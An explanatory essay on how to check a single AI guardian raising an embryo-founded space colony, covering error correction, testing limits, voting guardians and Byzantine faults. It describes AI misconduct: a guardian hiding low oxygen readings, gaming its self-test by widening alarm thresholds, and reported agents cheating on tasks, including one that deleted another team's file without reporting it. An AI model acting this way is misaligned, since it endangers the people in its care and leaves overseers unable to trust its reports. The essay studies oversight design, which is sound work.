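# Checks on a sole machine guardian of an isolated colony

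## A colony raised by one machine

Embryo space colonization is a proposal for settling planets around other stars without sending any living people to them. A robotic spacecraft would carry frozen human embryos for centuries or longer and build a settlement where it lands. Machines would then grow the embryos to birth in artificial wombs and raise the children. Nobody has attempted this, and parts of the technology do not exist. The proposal has a small literature, mostly on whether it could work and whether it would be right. The first colonists would depend for everything on an AI system, here called the guardian, that would raise them and run the colony's vital systems. No adult human would be present to supervise the guardian, which leaves the problem of what could check it.

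### What travels, and why no adult does

The main argument for sending embryos is that they allow a slow voyage. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, start from the common view that an interstellar mission should finish within the career of a scientist who works on it. That deadline requires very high speed, which causes most of the engineering problems, namely propulsion, enormous mass, impacts along the way and braking at the destination. A colony mission has no such deadline. It could travel on a solar sail, a thin sheet pushed by sunlight, if its passengers could survive the long voyage. Frozen adults might not, because cosmic rays could do them too much damage. Edwards (2021), in *Space ectogenesis*, adds that embryos are small enough to shield far better than astronauts, and puts the chance of a crewed ship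 ever reaching even the nearby stars close to zero.

Evidence on how well frozen embryos keep covers only short spans. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* describes a healthy baby born in July 2025 from an embryo frozen in 1994, more than 30 years earlier. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, uses one percent of the speed of light as a cautious cruising speed for small probes. At that speed, a trip to a planet 12 light years away would take 1,200 years, about 40 times as long as that embryo was stored. Edwards believes that storage could in theory last thousands or even millions of years, but nobody has tested this.

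Ivliev, writing about why no alien probes have turned up, gives a further reason to leave adults behind. A living colony must bring its life support, medicine, social continuity and government with it, while a machine seed can lie dormant, and its senders can launch many and accept that a lot will fail. Accepting those failures is reasonable for probes, but harder once there are children aboard.

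### What the machines must do on arrival

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, sort AI probes by what they must be able to do, and call a probe that can settle a world a Founder. A Founder has to find raw materials, design a habitat, build it and verify that it works, in a place no human has visited. Then it must raise the first generation to adulthood without help from adults, and perhaps look after them beyond that.

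A machine raising a colony would first have to bring children to birth, which is not yet possible. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, identifies the critical requirement as complete ectogenesis, the development of an early embryo into a newborn entirely outside the body. Current work starts later in pregnancy. According to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026), an Australian team is testing in sheep an artificial placenta that might one day give very premature babies another three or four weeks of growth. The team's leader puts clinical use at least 10 to 15 years away. Such devices connect through the umbilical cord, but an early embryo would first need tissue in which to implant, as Edwards points out in Cambridge University Press' *Embryo endgames*, a plain-language summary of the same paper.

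Upbringing is the less understood part. Crowl and colleagues suggested android surrogate parents running an expert system with good natural language. Hein and Baxter think this may be optimistic. They argue that we may need to know much more about what other people contribute to a child's development from infancy before we can replace parents. Some of that contribution is biological, since children may get some of their microbes from the people around them. For the social part, Hein and Baxter have only loosely comparable examples. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language among themselves in the 1970s, while the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that infants stranded without any adults would develop pathologically and die out. Neither example includes a capable machine carer, so both are weak evidence about how children raised by one would develop.

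Edwards is more hopeful. The children would grow up in a farm-like setting with animals, parent-like androids and cohorts of "siblings". If some infants fell ill for unknown reasons, the mission could delay further births until it found the cause. A weakness of this safeguard is that the guardian that raised the sick infants would also have to notice the illness, trace it (possibly to its own conduct) and decide to pause births.

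Designers have a reason to send only one guardian, because each could be heavy. Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe of the 2050s with computing power like that of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes: 40 for the computer, 100 for its solar cells, 100 for its radiators, and 20 for the rest. A second guardian would add much of that again. Weight may matter less later, since they extrapolate that the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090.

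### The exchange between Szocik and Edwards

The sharpest published disagreement about the proposal is in a pair of letters from May 2021. Szocik (2021), in *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive*, grants that embryo colonization would be a rational and quite effective way to preserve the species if the technology worked, but rejects it on two grounds. The first is that it departs from what saving humanity ought to mean. As Edwards reports the argument, Szocik wants some part of a living population to survive, with witnesses who can link the generations and tell the story. Without them, the colonists would in effect be a new species. The second ground is ethical and includes the colonists' claim to an assured quality of life.

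Edwards answers that the break between generations would be brief, and that anyone weighing the first colonists' sacrifices must also count the thriving generations who might follow. Balistreri (2023), in *Human Extinction, Artificial Womb and Intelligent Machines*, also holds that the judgement should include the interests of all possible later generations. This may be right as ethics, but it raises the stakes of the first upbringing, because whatever goes wrong there could pass to everyone who comes after.

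One remark in Edwards's letter matters more here than the main dispute. On whether distant colonies might turn to war or fanaticism, Edwards replies that they would be too far apart to have much more than radio contact. They might drift from accepted norms, as any society can, but they would at least start out with "whatever values the android guardians are programmed with". Edwards means this as reassurance, but it also shows that the colonists' first values would all come from one source. A child on Earth who learns something false or cruel at home will usually come across a teacher, a cousin or a library book that contradicts it. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint values on the colonists, and observe that parents and teachers on Earth pass on values too. They don't think holding back would be neutral either, since the odd circumstances of the colony's start would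 then shape the children instead.

Both sets of proponents rely on testing before launch. Edwards expects designers to have tested the missions thoroughly on Earth, and Hein and Baxter call testing mandatory. Hein and Baxter's test cases range from image recognition to mining and construction but don't include raising a child. They also treat preventing harmful actions by an AI that can modify itself as an unsolved problem. In their design, the computer is switched off between the stars for lack of power, but cosmic rays can still destroy its circuits, so the machine that starts up on arrival may differ slightly from the one engineers tested.

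### What the guardian controls

The guardian's power over the colony has four parts.

- Vital supplies: air, water, food, heat and medicine. In a sealed habitat, control of the oxygen alone would be enough for tyranny.
- Upbringing: how many children are born and when, who comforts them, what they learn to want and to fear.
- Information: lessons, the library, instrument readings and the radio link to Earth, along with the choice of which truths to withhold, if any.
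- Machines and records: the robots, workshops and doors, and the logs from which anyone would later have to work out what happened.

These four kinds of control are worse together than apart. A colonist who suspects the air is unsafe would look up a reading that the guardian supplies, in a log that the guardian keeps, using chemistry that the guardian taught. Edwards instead pictures a living world where people can breathe outdoors. The first kind of control would be much weaker there, but the other three would remain.

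The example here is an invented colony 12 light years from Earth, where one guardian runs a sealed habitat of 200 people. Forty of them are grown colonists, meaning they are old enough to hold powers of their own under the colony's rules. The oldest is 25.

On Earth, many of the checks on parents come from outside the home. *The Participation Game* (2023), a paper that looks to existing kinds of oversight for models of AI governance, notes that parents face considerable accountability for the care of their children, and that even pet owners face some. The guardian in the example faces less than a pet owner does. The colony has no press, no neighbours to notice a thin or frightened child, and no court unless the guardian sets one up and supplies it. Nobody can leave, because there is no other settlement.

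The remaining check is Earth, but a message takes 12 years each way, so a colonist who asks a question at 16 hears the answer at 40. Replies that arrive today respond to reports sent 24 years ago, when the oldest colonist was one, so the colony has not yet received any comment from Earth on the treatment of a child past infancy. Both questions and answers also pass through the guardian's radio.

### Three ways to get the oxygen wrong

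A guardian can fail its colonists through malfunction or deception. It malfunctions when it is wrong, or acts wrongly, without intending to mislead them; the cause may be a hardware fault, gradual drift or a design error. It deceives when it causes colonists to believe something it internally represents as false, either by lying or by deliberately leaving something out.

Suppose the children in the dormitory have headaches because the air is only 15 percent oxygen, but the panel shows a normal 21 percent. The sensor may have aged, in which case the guardian is unknowingly passing on a false reading.

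The fault could also lie in the design, even if every sensor works. The designers might have defined safe air as 21 percent oxygen, as on Earth, and overlooked that the habitat runs at about 70 percent of Earth's sea-level pressure. At that pressure, each breath contains less oxygen, so the children would be breathing as if they lived at 3,000 metres. New sensors would not fix this, and a second guardian built to the same plans would also classify the air as safe.

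The guardian would be deceiving people if the sensor reported 15 percent and the guardian registered that reading but displayed "normal" anyway. This would be true even if it had a kind motive, such as avoiding panic while it repaired a pump.

Colonists in the dormitory can't tell the three cases apart, but each calls for a different remedy. A spare sensor exposes the case caused by ageing but doesn't help with the design error. It helps against deception only if the colonists can read it without going through the guardian.

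### Three periods in the colony's life

The colonists' ability to check the guardian depends on how many of them have grown up. In the first period they are all children, so any check must be in place before the first birth and must work without human judgement. In the second period a few adults can hold keys, inspect records and refuse consent, but they are outnumbered by the children in the guardian's care and learned nearly everything they know from the guardian. In the third period adults are the majority. There are then enough of them to take over the guardian's work, but whether they have the skill depends on what it taught them.

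The example colony is in the second period. Its figures fit a steady eight births a year with adulthood at 21. The first period would then have lasted 21 years from the first birth. If that pace holds, and ignoring deaths and any children the colonists have themselves, adults will become a majority in about 16 years. The answer to a question sent to Earth today would arrive eight years after that.

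### What has been published

Nobody appears to have published a design for checks on a guardian in this position. The nearest thing is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI with overwhelming power over the colony the probe founds. The AI would enforce a short code: respect others' property, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Like the guardian, it would be a single machine that no colonist could challenge. Forethought recognises that a bug common to all the copies would endanger every colony at once, but that varying the designs would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the machine would enforce only the narrow code.

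That condition is hard to carry over to a guardian, because raising children is far from a narrow, precisely specified job. The nightwatchman protects outsiders from the colony and otherwise leaves the inhabitants to govern themselves, whereas a guardian has to protect the inhabitants and be involved in nearly everything they do.

The evidence has to come from other fields. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers know a lot about getting reliable answers from unreliable parts, and cryptographers know a lot about making tampering detectable. The law has long limited people who hold power on behalf of others. Researchers now also test AI systems directly for error and deceit. Almost all of this work assumes that an adult can come and check, but the colony has no adults for its first two decades.

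## What a single guardian can check in itself

The simplest mission would carry one guardian and rely on it to find its own faults. Engineers have built self-checking machines for decades, and some of their methods work very well against broken parts but much less well against bad decisions. Some reasons to want a single guardian have nothing to do with how well it can check itself.

### The case for one guardian

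A single guardian gives children one set of rules and one explanation of them, but this consistency is a weaker argument for having only one guardian than it first seems. If two guardians disagreed about when a seven-year-old may go near the airlock, the children would soon learn which one to ask. They might also learn that someone in charge can be wrong, as many children on Earth may learn from parents who disagree, and that lesson would be very useful in this colony.

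Speed is a better argument for a single guardian. If a meteorite punctures the habitat, a single guardian can close the bulkhead doors immediately. Two guardians with equal powers might deadlock, with one trying to seal the damaged section and the other holding its doors open for the people inside. For the first 21 years, the colony would have no adult to break the tie. But few decisions are this urgent, and designers could put one machine in charge of emergencies while sharing out slower decisions, such as how many children to have.

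Sending one guardian also saves weight. Hein and Baxter describe a similar trade-off for a probe that explores with a fleet of smaller ones. Having one main computer do the fleet's difficult computing might be more efficient, but riskier if that computer fails. Spreading the computing across the fleet would be more reliable, but the probe would have to make computers at its destination, which might be hard.

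Finally, designers who send one guardian can send the best one they have. Present AI systems differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, showed the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The worst results, listed in the journalist Hamza Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

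Given that spread, a second or third system could easily be worse than the first, although a vote among separately built systems might make up for it. But the order near the top is uncertain, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. A low score on such tasks is also weak evidence about how a model would raise a child.

Adding other agents might even make a good guardian worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. But a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see, so a lack of examples doesn't guarantee honesty either.

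### Checks on the hardware

Cosmic rays and ageing parts can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1. Error-correcting memory repairs this by storing extra check bits, each of which records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each possible single flip causes a different combination of mismatches, which the hardware uses to locate the flipped bit and flip it back. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can correct any one error and detect any two, but three errors in the same 64 bits can get through.

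Error correction preserves whatever the guardian stored, right or wrong. If the designers had entered the wrong value for the safe oxygen level, the memory would keep that value for decades.

Spare parts protect the processors in a similar way. Three processors run the same program on the same inputs, and a simple circuit passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. If each processor is wrong with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million when *p* is one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the processors have separate housings and power supplies, no electrical connection to each other, and enough shielding.

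Over decades, though, parts wear out for good. After one processor dies, the guardian can detect a mismatch between the other two but cannot tell which is right. By the same formula, the trio eventually becomes more likely to fail than a single processor. If each processor has a 60 percent chance of having died by some date, there is a 65 percent chance that at least two have. A guardian would therefore have to make and fit replacements, and judge correctly when it needed them.

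A watchdog timer catches a computer that has frozen. It is a separate counter that runs down to zero, perhaps over a second, unless the main program resets it. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and triggers a restart. The timer would not catch a guardian that gives the children the wrong dose of medicine every morning, because that guardian would still reset it on schedule.

To detect slow changes, designers can seal a copy of the guardian's original program in memory that nothing can overwrite, and have the guardian compare its running program with that copy. It can save time by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change unpredictably if the data changes at all. The comparison can reveal damage or tampering, but not errors that were already in the original program. It has to run on separate, simple hardware, because a damaged guardian might wrongly report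 a match.

Learning makes the comparison harder to interpret. After 25 years, the guardian in the example colony ought to differ from its sealed copy, since it has come to know 200 people. Comparing hashes shows that something has changed, but can't distinguish useful experience from drift. If designers froze the program and let only its stored memories grow, the guardian's conduct could still drift while the program matched the copy, because an AI system acts on its memories as well as its program.

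The last resort is to restore a backup, which works if the backup is older than the fault. Suppose the example guardian's judgement began to drift seven years ago and it has only just noticed. Every backup since then contains some of the drift. A guardian restored from a clean backup would not know the colony's 56 youngest children. Separate medical and school records would help it catch up, if the drifting guardian had kept them accurately.

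### "Long Shot"

Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot" (1972) imagines a machine in this kind of decline. As Hein and Baxter retell it, people on Earth hurriedly launch a 10,000-year mission to carry embryos to Alpha Centauri because the sun is about to become lethally bright. The ship's AI, Ilse, has trained in Earth orbit to navigate and survey planets. As its components fail on the way, Ilse gradually loses its memory and its ability to think, struggles to complete its tasks, and at one point forgets what the mission is for. A last-resort backup memory still allows the embryos to be nurtured, and the story ends before Ilse has to raise any children.

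Ilse's story is fiction and proves nothing about real computers, but it illustrates a weakness in self-checking. A machine needs a standard to compare itself with in order to notice that it has declined, and Ilse lost its memory of the mission. A backup separate from the working memory avoids that problem. People could have stored the knowledge Ilse lost because they had it at launch, but a guardian 20 years into raising children would depend on a great deal that nobody knew then.

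### Errors of judgement

The hardware checks all test whether the guardian is still running as its designers intended. They would miss many of the ways it could harm the colonists. If the guardian hid a low oxygen reading, for example, there would be no hardware fault to find.

Butler and Finelli explain why spare hardware doesn't help with mistakes in a program. Unlike hardware failures caused by wear, software faults are there from the beginning and show up when a particular input arrives. Identical processors running the same faulty program will therefore make the same mistake on the same input, and the vote between them will be unanimous.

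A guardian could try to catch its mistakes by thinking again, and there is some evidence on how well this would work. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, but they got every variant right every time in an average of only 85.8 percent of the families. The best model did so in 92.4 percent; Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures probably exaggerate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, since each family was based on a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

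The same five models succeeded in every family when they had several tries and needed only one success, so many of their failures were evidently lapses on questions they could answer. A guardian could reduce such lapses by answering an important question several times and acting on the most common answer. This would not correct a mistake it makes every time. It might also help least with camera images, which a guardian would rely on to notice a rash or a child who has stopped eating. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results there far less than on text.

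Models also seem to be poor judges of their own conduct. Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five leading models, and all of them took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The institute found the cheating with a separate AI monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions. The monitor may have missed cases, so the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds.

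A guardian could cheat on a self-test. Suppose its daily test requires that no oxygen alarm is sounding. If a faulty pump sets off the alarm, the guardian could pass by repairing the pump or by widening the range of readings that count as normal.

Hein and Baxter discuss a design that looks stricter, the Gödel machine. This theoretical program rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected total reward. The proof would rule out careless changes, but the machine's own scoring rule defines "reward", and the machine can rewrite that rule too. If the rule gave points for alarms staying silent, a valid proof could support widening the range.

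### How long a test would have to run

If the guardian can't find its own errors of judgement, its designers would want to find them before launch. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. They had aircraft and nuclear reactors in mind, but the core of their argument concerns only the software's inputs and outputs, so it applies to an AI model as well.

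A tester has to wait for failures to count them, and very reliable systems hardly ever fail. If a system runs for an average time *θ* before failing, and testers run *n* copies at once, replacing any that fail, the average wait for failure number *r* is *θr*/*n*. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

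A guardian's designers might accept far worse odds than that. Suppose they allow a 1 percent chance of an error that destroys the colony during the 21 years before anyone has grown up. Those years contain about 184,000 hours, so the guardian may fail at most once in 18 million hours, or about 2,090 years. That rate is still ultrareliable by Butler and Finelli's definition, which is less than one failure in ten million hours. The table applies their formula to a guardian that just meets the 18-million-hour target.

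| Guardians on test | Average wait for first failure | Average wait for third failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 209 years | 627 years |
| 100 | 21 years | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 11 weeks | 33 weeks |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of how often the guardian fails. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testers would need about three failures to distinguish this guardian from one ten times worse with little chance of mistaking either for the other.

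A smaller test might run ten guardians for ten years. Even if each guardian had a 47 percent chance of destroying its colony within 21 years, all ten would get through the test without a failure about one time in twenty.

Besides counting failures, developers fix the bugs they find, and could try to predict the final failure rate from how quickly the program improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate of a small program fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over six versions. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even for a slow system that handles one input a minute. Finding the last bug alone would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take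 between 19 and 66 years.

Having separately written programs vote would not help either, because showing by experiment that they fail independently would take just as impractically long. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification avoids the wait, and could be very useful for something like a valve controller, where engineers can write down exactly what the program must do. But a proof would not have caught the oxygen mistake, which was in the specification, and it can't be applied to bringing up a child, because nobody has a specification for that.

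Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. An AI developer might run 10,000 guardians in simulated colonies, as in the bottom row of the table, but the simulated children would have to need, misunderstand and resent the same things as real ones. Hein and Baxter doubt that we know enough about what children need from the people around them.

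The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if it doesn't, testers would have to repeat the exercise for each stage of the mission. A guardian's work changes greatly between its first year, when it has eight infants, and its twentieth, when it also has teenagers who have learned everything from it. Running 10,000 copies for 11 weeks from the first birth would produce a lot of evidence about how guardians look after newborns, but little about how they raise teenagers.

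## Several guardians that vote

Testing before launch can't show that one guardian is safe enough to raise a colony, so designers might send several and have them vote. Voting can remove many of the errors that a guardian would make alone. It also adds parts that can fail and ways for the system to get stuck. Engineers have met many of these problems in spacecraft, aircraft and railways.

### How a vote would work

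Suppose the example colony has three guardians, A, B and C, instead of one. Guardian A concludes that the embryos still in storage have thawed and spoiled, and proposes to discard them. B and C receive the proposal and the evidence for it, such as the freezer's temperature record. Each guardian decides how to vote before seeing the other votes, so that an early vote can't sway the rest. It then sends a short message with its name, the proposal's number and a yes or no. A counting device adds up the votes and, if enough are yes, sends the command to the robot that empties the freezer.

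The robot must obey only the counting device. If A could also command the robot directly, B and C would merely be giving advice.

Some of a guardian's work can't be decided by vote. Three guardians comforting the same child would choose different words, so there would be no majority, even though all three might be fine. Voting suits questions with only a few possible answers. It also works for a quantity such as the oxygen setting, because the counting device can take the middle of three values, so one wild value has little effect.

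### What the vote gains

Suppose each of three guardians answers 5 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, independently of the others. By the formula for three spare processors, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the majority would be wrong 0.725 percent of the time, about a seventh as often as one guardian. With five guardians, the rate would fall to about 0.12 percent.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem applies to a choice between two options, decided by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

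If each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a rare illness looks so much like a common one that each guardian has a 60 percent chance of confusing them. A majority of three would be wrong 65 percent of the time, and a majority of five 68 percent.

The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in tension, and that the claim that huge groups are nearly infallible rests on premises nobody has justified. They do accept that larger groups are more reliable. The rare illness shows one way the assumptions can conflict. Guardians that are right 95 percent of the time overall may still all be misled by the same few questions, and on those questions they are neither competent nor, in effect, independent. The 0.725 percent is therefore a best case, and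 guardians with similar designs could be wrong much more often.

### How many votes an act should need

A majority is only one possible threshold. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a proposal passes when at least *k* of *n* voters approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes how the choice of *k* trades off the risk of rejecting a good proposal against the risk of approving a bad one.

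If each member independently approves a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* of them approve is C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Adding up these chances for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the probability that the proposal passes. The table shows this probability for three guardians that each approve 95 percent of good proposals and 5 percent of bad ones.

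| Votes needed | Good proposals blocked | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates bad acts, but it blocks about one good act in seven. Letting a single vote suffice does the reverse.

The best voting rule depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one ratio, which is the odds that a proposal is bad, times the harm a bad one does, divided by the benefit of a good one. If the ratio is 1 and members make both errors equally often, majority rule is best. The best rule tends to require more votes as the ratio rises.

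When a guardian is right 19 times out of 20, its yes vote multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 19, and its no vote divides them by 19. The colony should therefore require one yes vote if the ratio is below 1/19, two if it is between 1/19 and 19, and three if it is between 19 and 6,859 (19³). Above that, the colony should not act even if all three guardians vote yes.

Discarding the embryos can't be undone. If such proposals are wrong half the time, and a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as correctly discarding them does good, the ratio is 1,000 and the rule should be unanimity. If a mistake did 10,000 times as much harm, the guardians should not make the decision at all, and the embryos should stay frozen until there are enough adults to decide.

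An emergency repair, such as closing a valve on a suspected leak, looks like the opposite case. If an unnecessary closure does a hundredth of the harm that a necessary one prevents, and half the alarms are real, the ratio is 1/100 and one vote should be enough. But if only one alarm in a hundred is real, the ratio rises to about 1 and a majority is better. A colony could start with the one-vote rule and require more votes if most of the alarms prove false.

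The harm of teaching a bad school lesson may roughly equal the benefit of teaching a good one, so a majority vote would be enough to approve a new lesson. This assumes the children can unlearn a bad lesson later. A lesson that taught them never to question a guardian might need the same voting rule as decisions about the embryos.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members share the same aims and differ only in judgement. If one of three guardians instead always votes for the wrong side, the majority errs whenever either of the others does, which is 9.75 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as one honest guardian alone. With five guardians, one of them hostile, the majority errs 1.4 percent of the time. A hostile guardian could also block any act that needs a unanimous vote and carry out any act that needs only one vote. The one-vote rule should therefore cover only acts that the other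 guardians can quickly reverse.

### Guardians that tell each other different things

A hostile guardian can do more harm by giving the others conflicting messages than by voting wrongly. For example, after a meteorite strike, A surveys the damage and tells B to seal the section but tells C to wait. B closes its doors while C keeps pumping air into the section. Engineers class this as a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a part may behave in any way at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

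B and C could try to protect themselves by comparing the messages they received. Lamport and colleagues require two things of any such method: the honest participants must all act on the same message, and if the sender is honest, they must act on what it sent. They prove that no method can guarantee both when one of three participants lies.

Suppose A honestly tells B to seal the section, but C lies and reports that A said to wait. B must obey A, because A is honest. Now suppose that A is the liar and C is honest, as in the example. B receives exactly the same messages as before, so it must again seal the section. C is in the mirror-image position and must wait. Two honest guardians have now done opposite things. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are especially treacherous in this area, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.)

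A fourth guardian, D, solves the problem. A sends its message to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each acts on the majority of the three reports it has. If A is honest and one of the others lies, each honest recipient still has two true reports out of three. If A is the liar, then B, C and D are all honest, so they have the same three reports and reach the same result. In general, tolerating *f* liars requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

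This number falls if each guardian signs its messages with a code that only it can produce but everybody can check. C can then no longer forge an order from A. If A sends two conflicting orders, B and C will find A's signature on both and know that A is faulty. The honest participants can agree however many liars there are.

Simple voting on outputs needs fewer guardians than unsigned agreement because it assumes that all the guardians already have the same evidence. If the honest ones then reach the same answer, 2*f* + 1 guardians are enough, since at least *f* + 1 honest votes will outnumber those of *f* liars. The table shows how many guardians each task needs.

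| Liars | Outvoting them, with shared evidence | Agreeing on a message, unsigned | Agreeing on a message, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

A colony has to do both, so it needs the larger number, which for coping with one liar is four guardians if messages are unsigned and three if they are signed. By Hein and Baxter's estimate for a probe of the 2050s, signatures would save roughly another 260 tonnes. But the signatures would have to withstand deliberate forgery. Lamport and colleagues note that simple arithmetic is enough to stop a randomly failing machine from producing a valid signature, while stopping an intelligent forger is a problem in cryptography. In the colony, the forger might also control the robots that repair the other guardians, and could try to read those guardians' secret codes directly from the hardware.

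Agreement doesn't make the evidence true either. If a broken oxygen sensor sends the same wrong reading to every guardian, they will all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sensors for important readings, and still require the machines to agree on what each sensor reported.

### Five computers on the Space Shuttle

Four computers controlled the Space Shuttle's first launch on April 12, 1981, and a fifth stood ready to take over (*The rise and fall of IBM's 4 Pi aerospace computers*, 2026). The Shuttle needed four so that it could survive two failures. If one computer failed, two of the remaining three could still outvote another faulty one (Cox, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*, 2007).

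*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how the four computers checked each other. They ran the same program on the same readings. In every cycle, each computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. If another computer's total differed from its own twice in a row, it voted that the other had failed. Two such votes against a computer triggered a warning on the crew's panel, and the crew could then shut that computer down.

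The wing controls could overcome a fault without action by the crew. Each computer drove one of four hydraulic channels that pushed on the same mechanism, so three working channels could overpower a faulty one. The mechanism also bypassed any channel whose pressure stayed too far from the others'.

After two failures this protection weakened. Neither of the last two computers could outvote the other, and their hydraulic channels could push against each other, which Sklaroff calls a "standoff". Each computer then had to rely on self-tests, which found about 89 percent of the critical faults in its central processor. Sklaroff calculates that running two computers is no safer than running one if the crew removes the faulty one only half the time. If the crew always removes it, the risk of losing the whole set is 5.5 times lower. The colony would have nobody to remove a faulty computer for its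 first 21 years.

The Shuttle's method also depended on identical computers producing identical outputs from identical inputs, so any lasting mismatch meant that something was broken. Guardians that learn from different conversations with the children would sometimes disagree even when all of them were working properly. A guardian in the minority might therefore be faulty, or it might have noticed something the others missed.

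In Sklaroff's account, the fifth computer handled non-critical work. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, engineers later worried that one software error could affect all four main computers at once, so they loaded the fifth with separately written software that could bring the crew home, and gave the crew a manual switch to it. Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* quotes Shuttle documentation that says a different company created this software.

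The new safeguard delayed the first launch by two days. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, the crew and technicians found that they could not start the backup software. In an account summarised by NASA, Jack Garman of its Johnson Space Center explains that the fifth computer could not have started properly while the other four were already running their own software.

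NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a Byzantine fault on the Space Shuttle in May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124. One of the four main computers began to disagree with the rest, and three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the others. During troubleshooting the last two split as well. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to the computers, none of which was faulty. The crack weakened the unit's signals, so some of the computers' receivers could read bits that others missed. Four computers should have been enough to cope with this, but the fault-handling software was not designed for it. Engineers stopped the countdown while they traced the fault and replaced the unit, but a colony would have to keep running during the repair.

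### When the guardians can't agree

If the colony had only two guardians, each with a 5 percent error rate, and acted only when both agreed, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of yes-or-no questions. They would disagree on another 9.5 percent, leaving the colony unable to act.

That can be an excellent trade where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples of systems that ran two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs continued to disagree, and the pilots could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

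If the guardians disagree about how to run the oxygen plant, the colony can't safely switch it off, because everyone would die once the reserve ran out. Designers could allow more time to resolve the disagreement by adding large oxygen tanks, or a simple controller that holds the last setting the guardians agreed on. Other decisions, such as adding a school lesson or starting the next pregnancy, can wait more easily. But leaving an earlier decision in place can also do harm, since a child's medicine dose that was right last year may be too small now.

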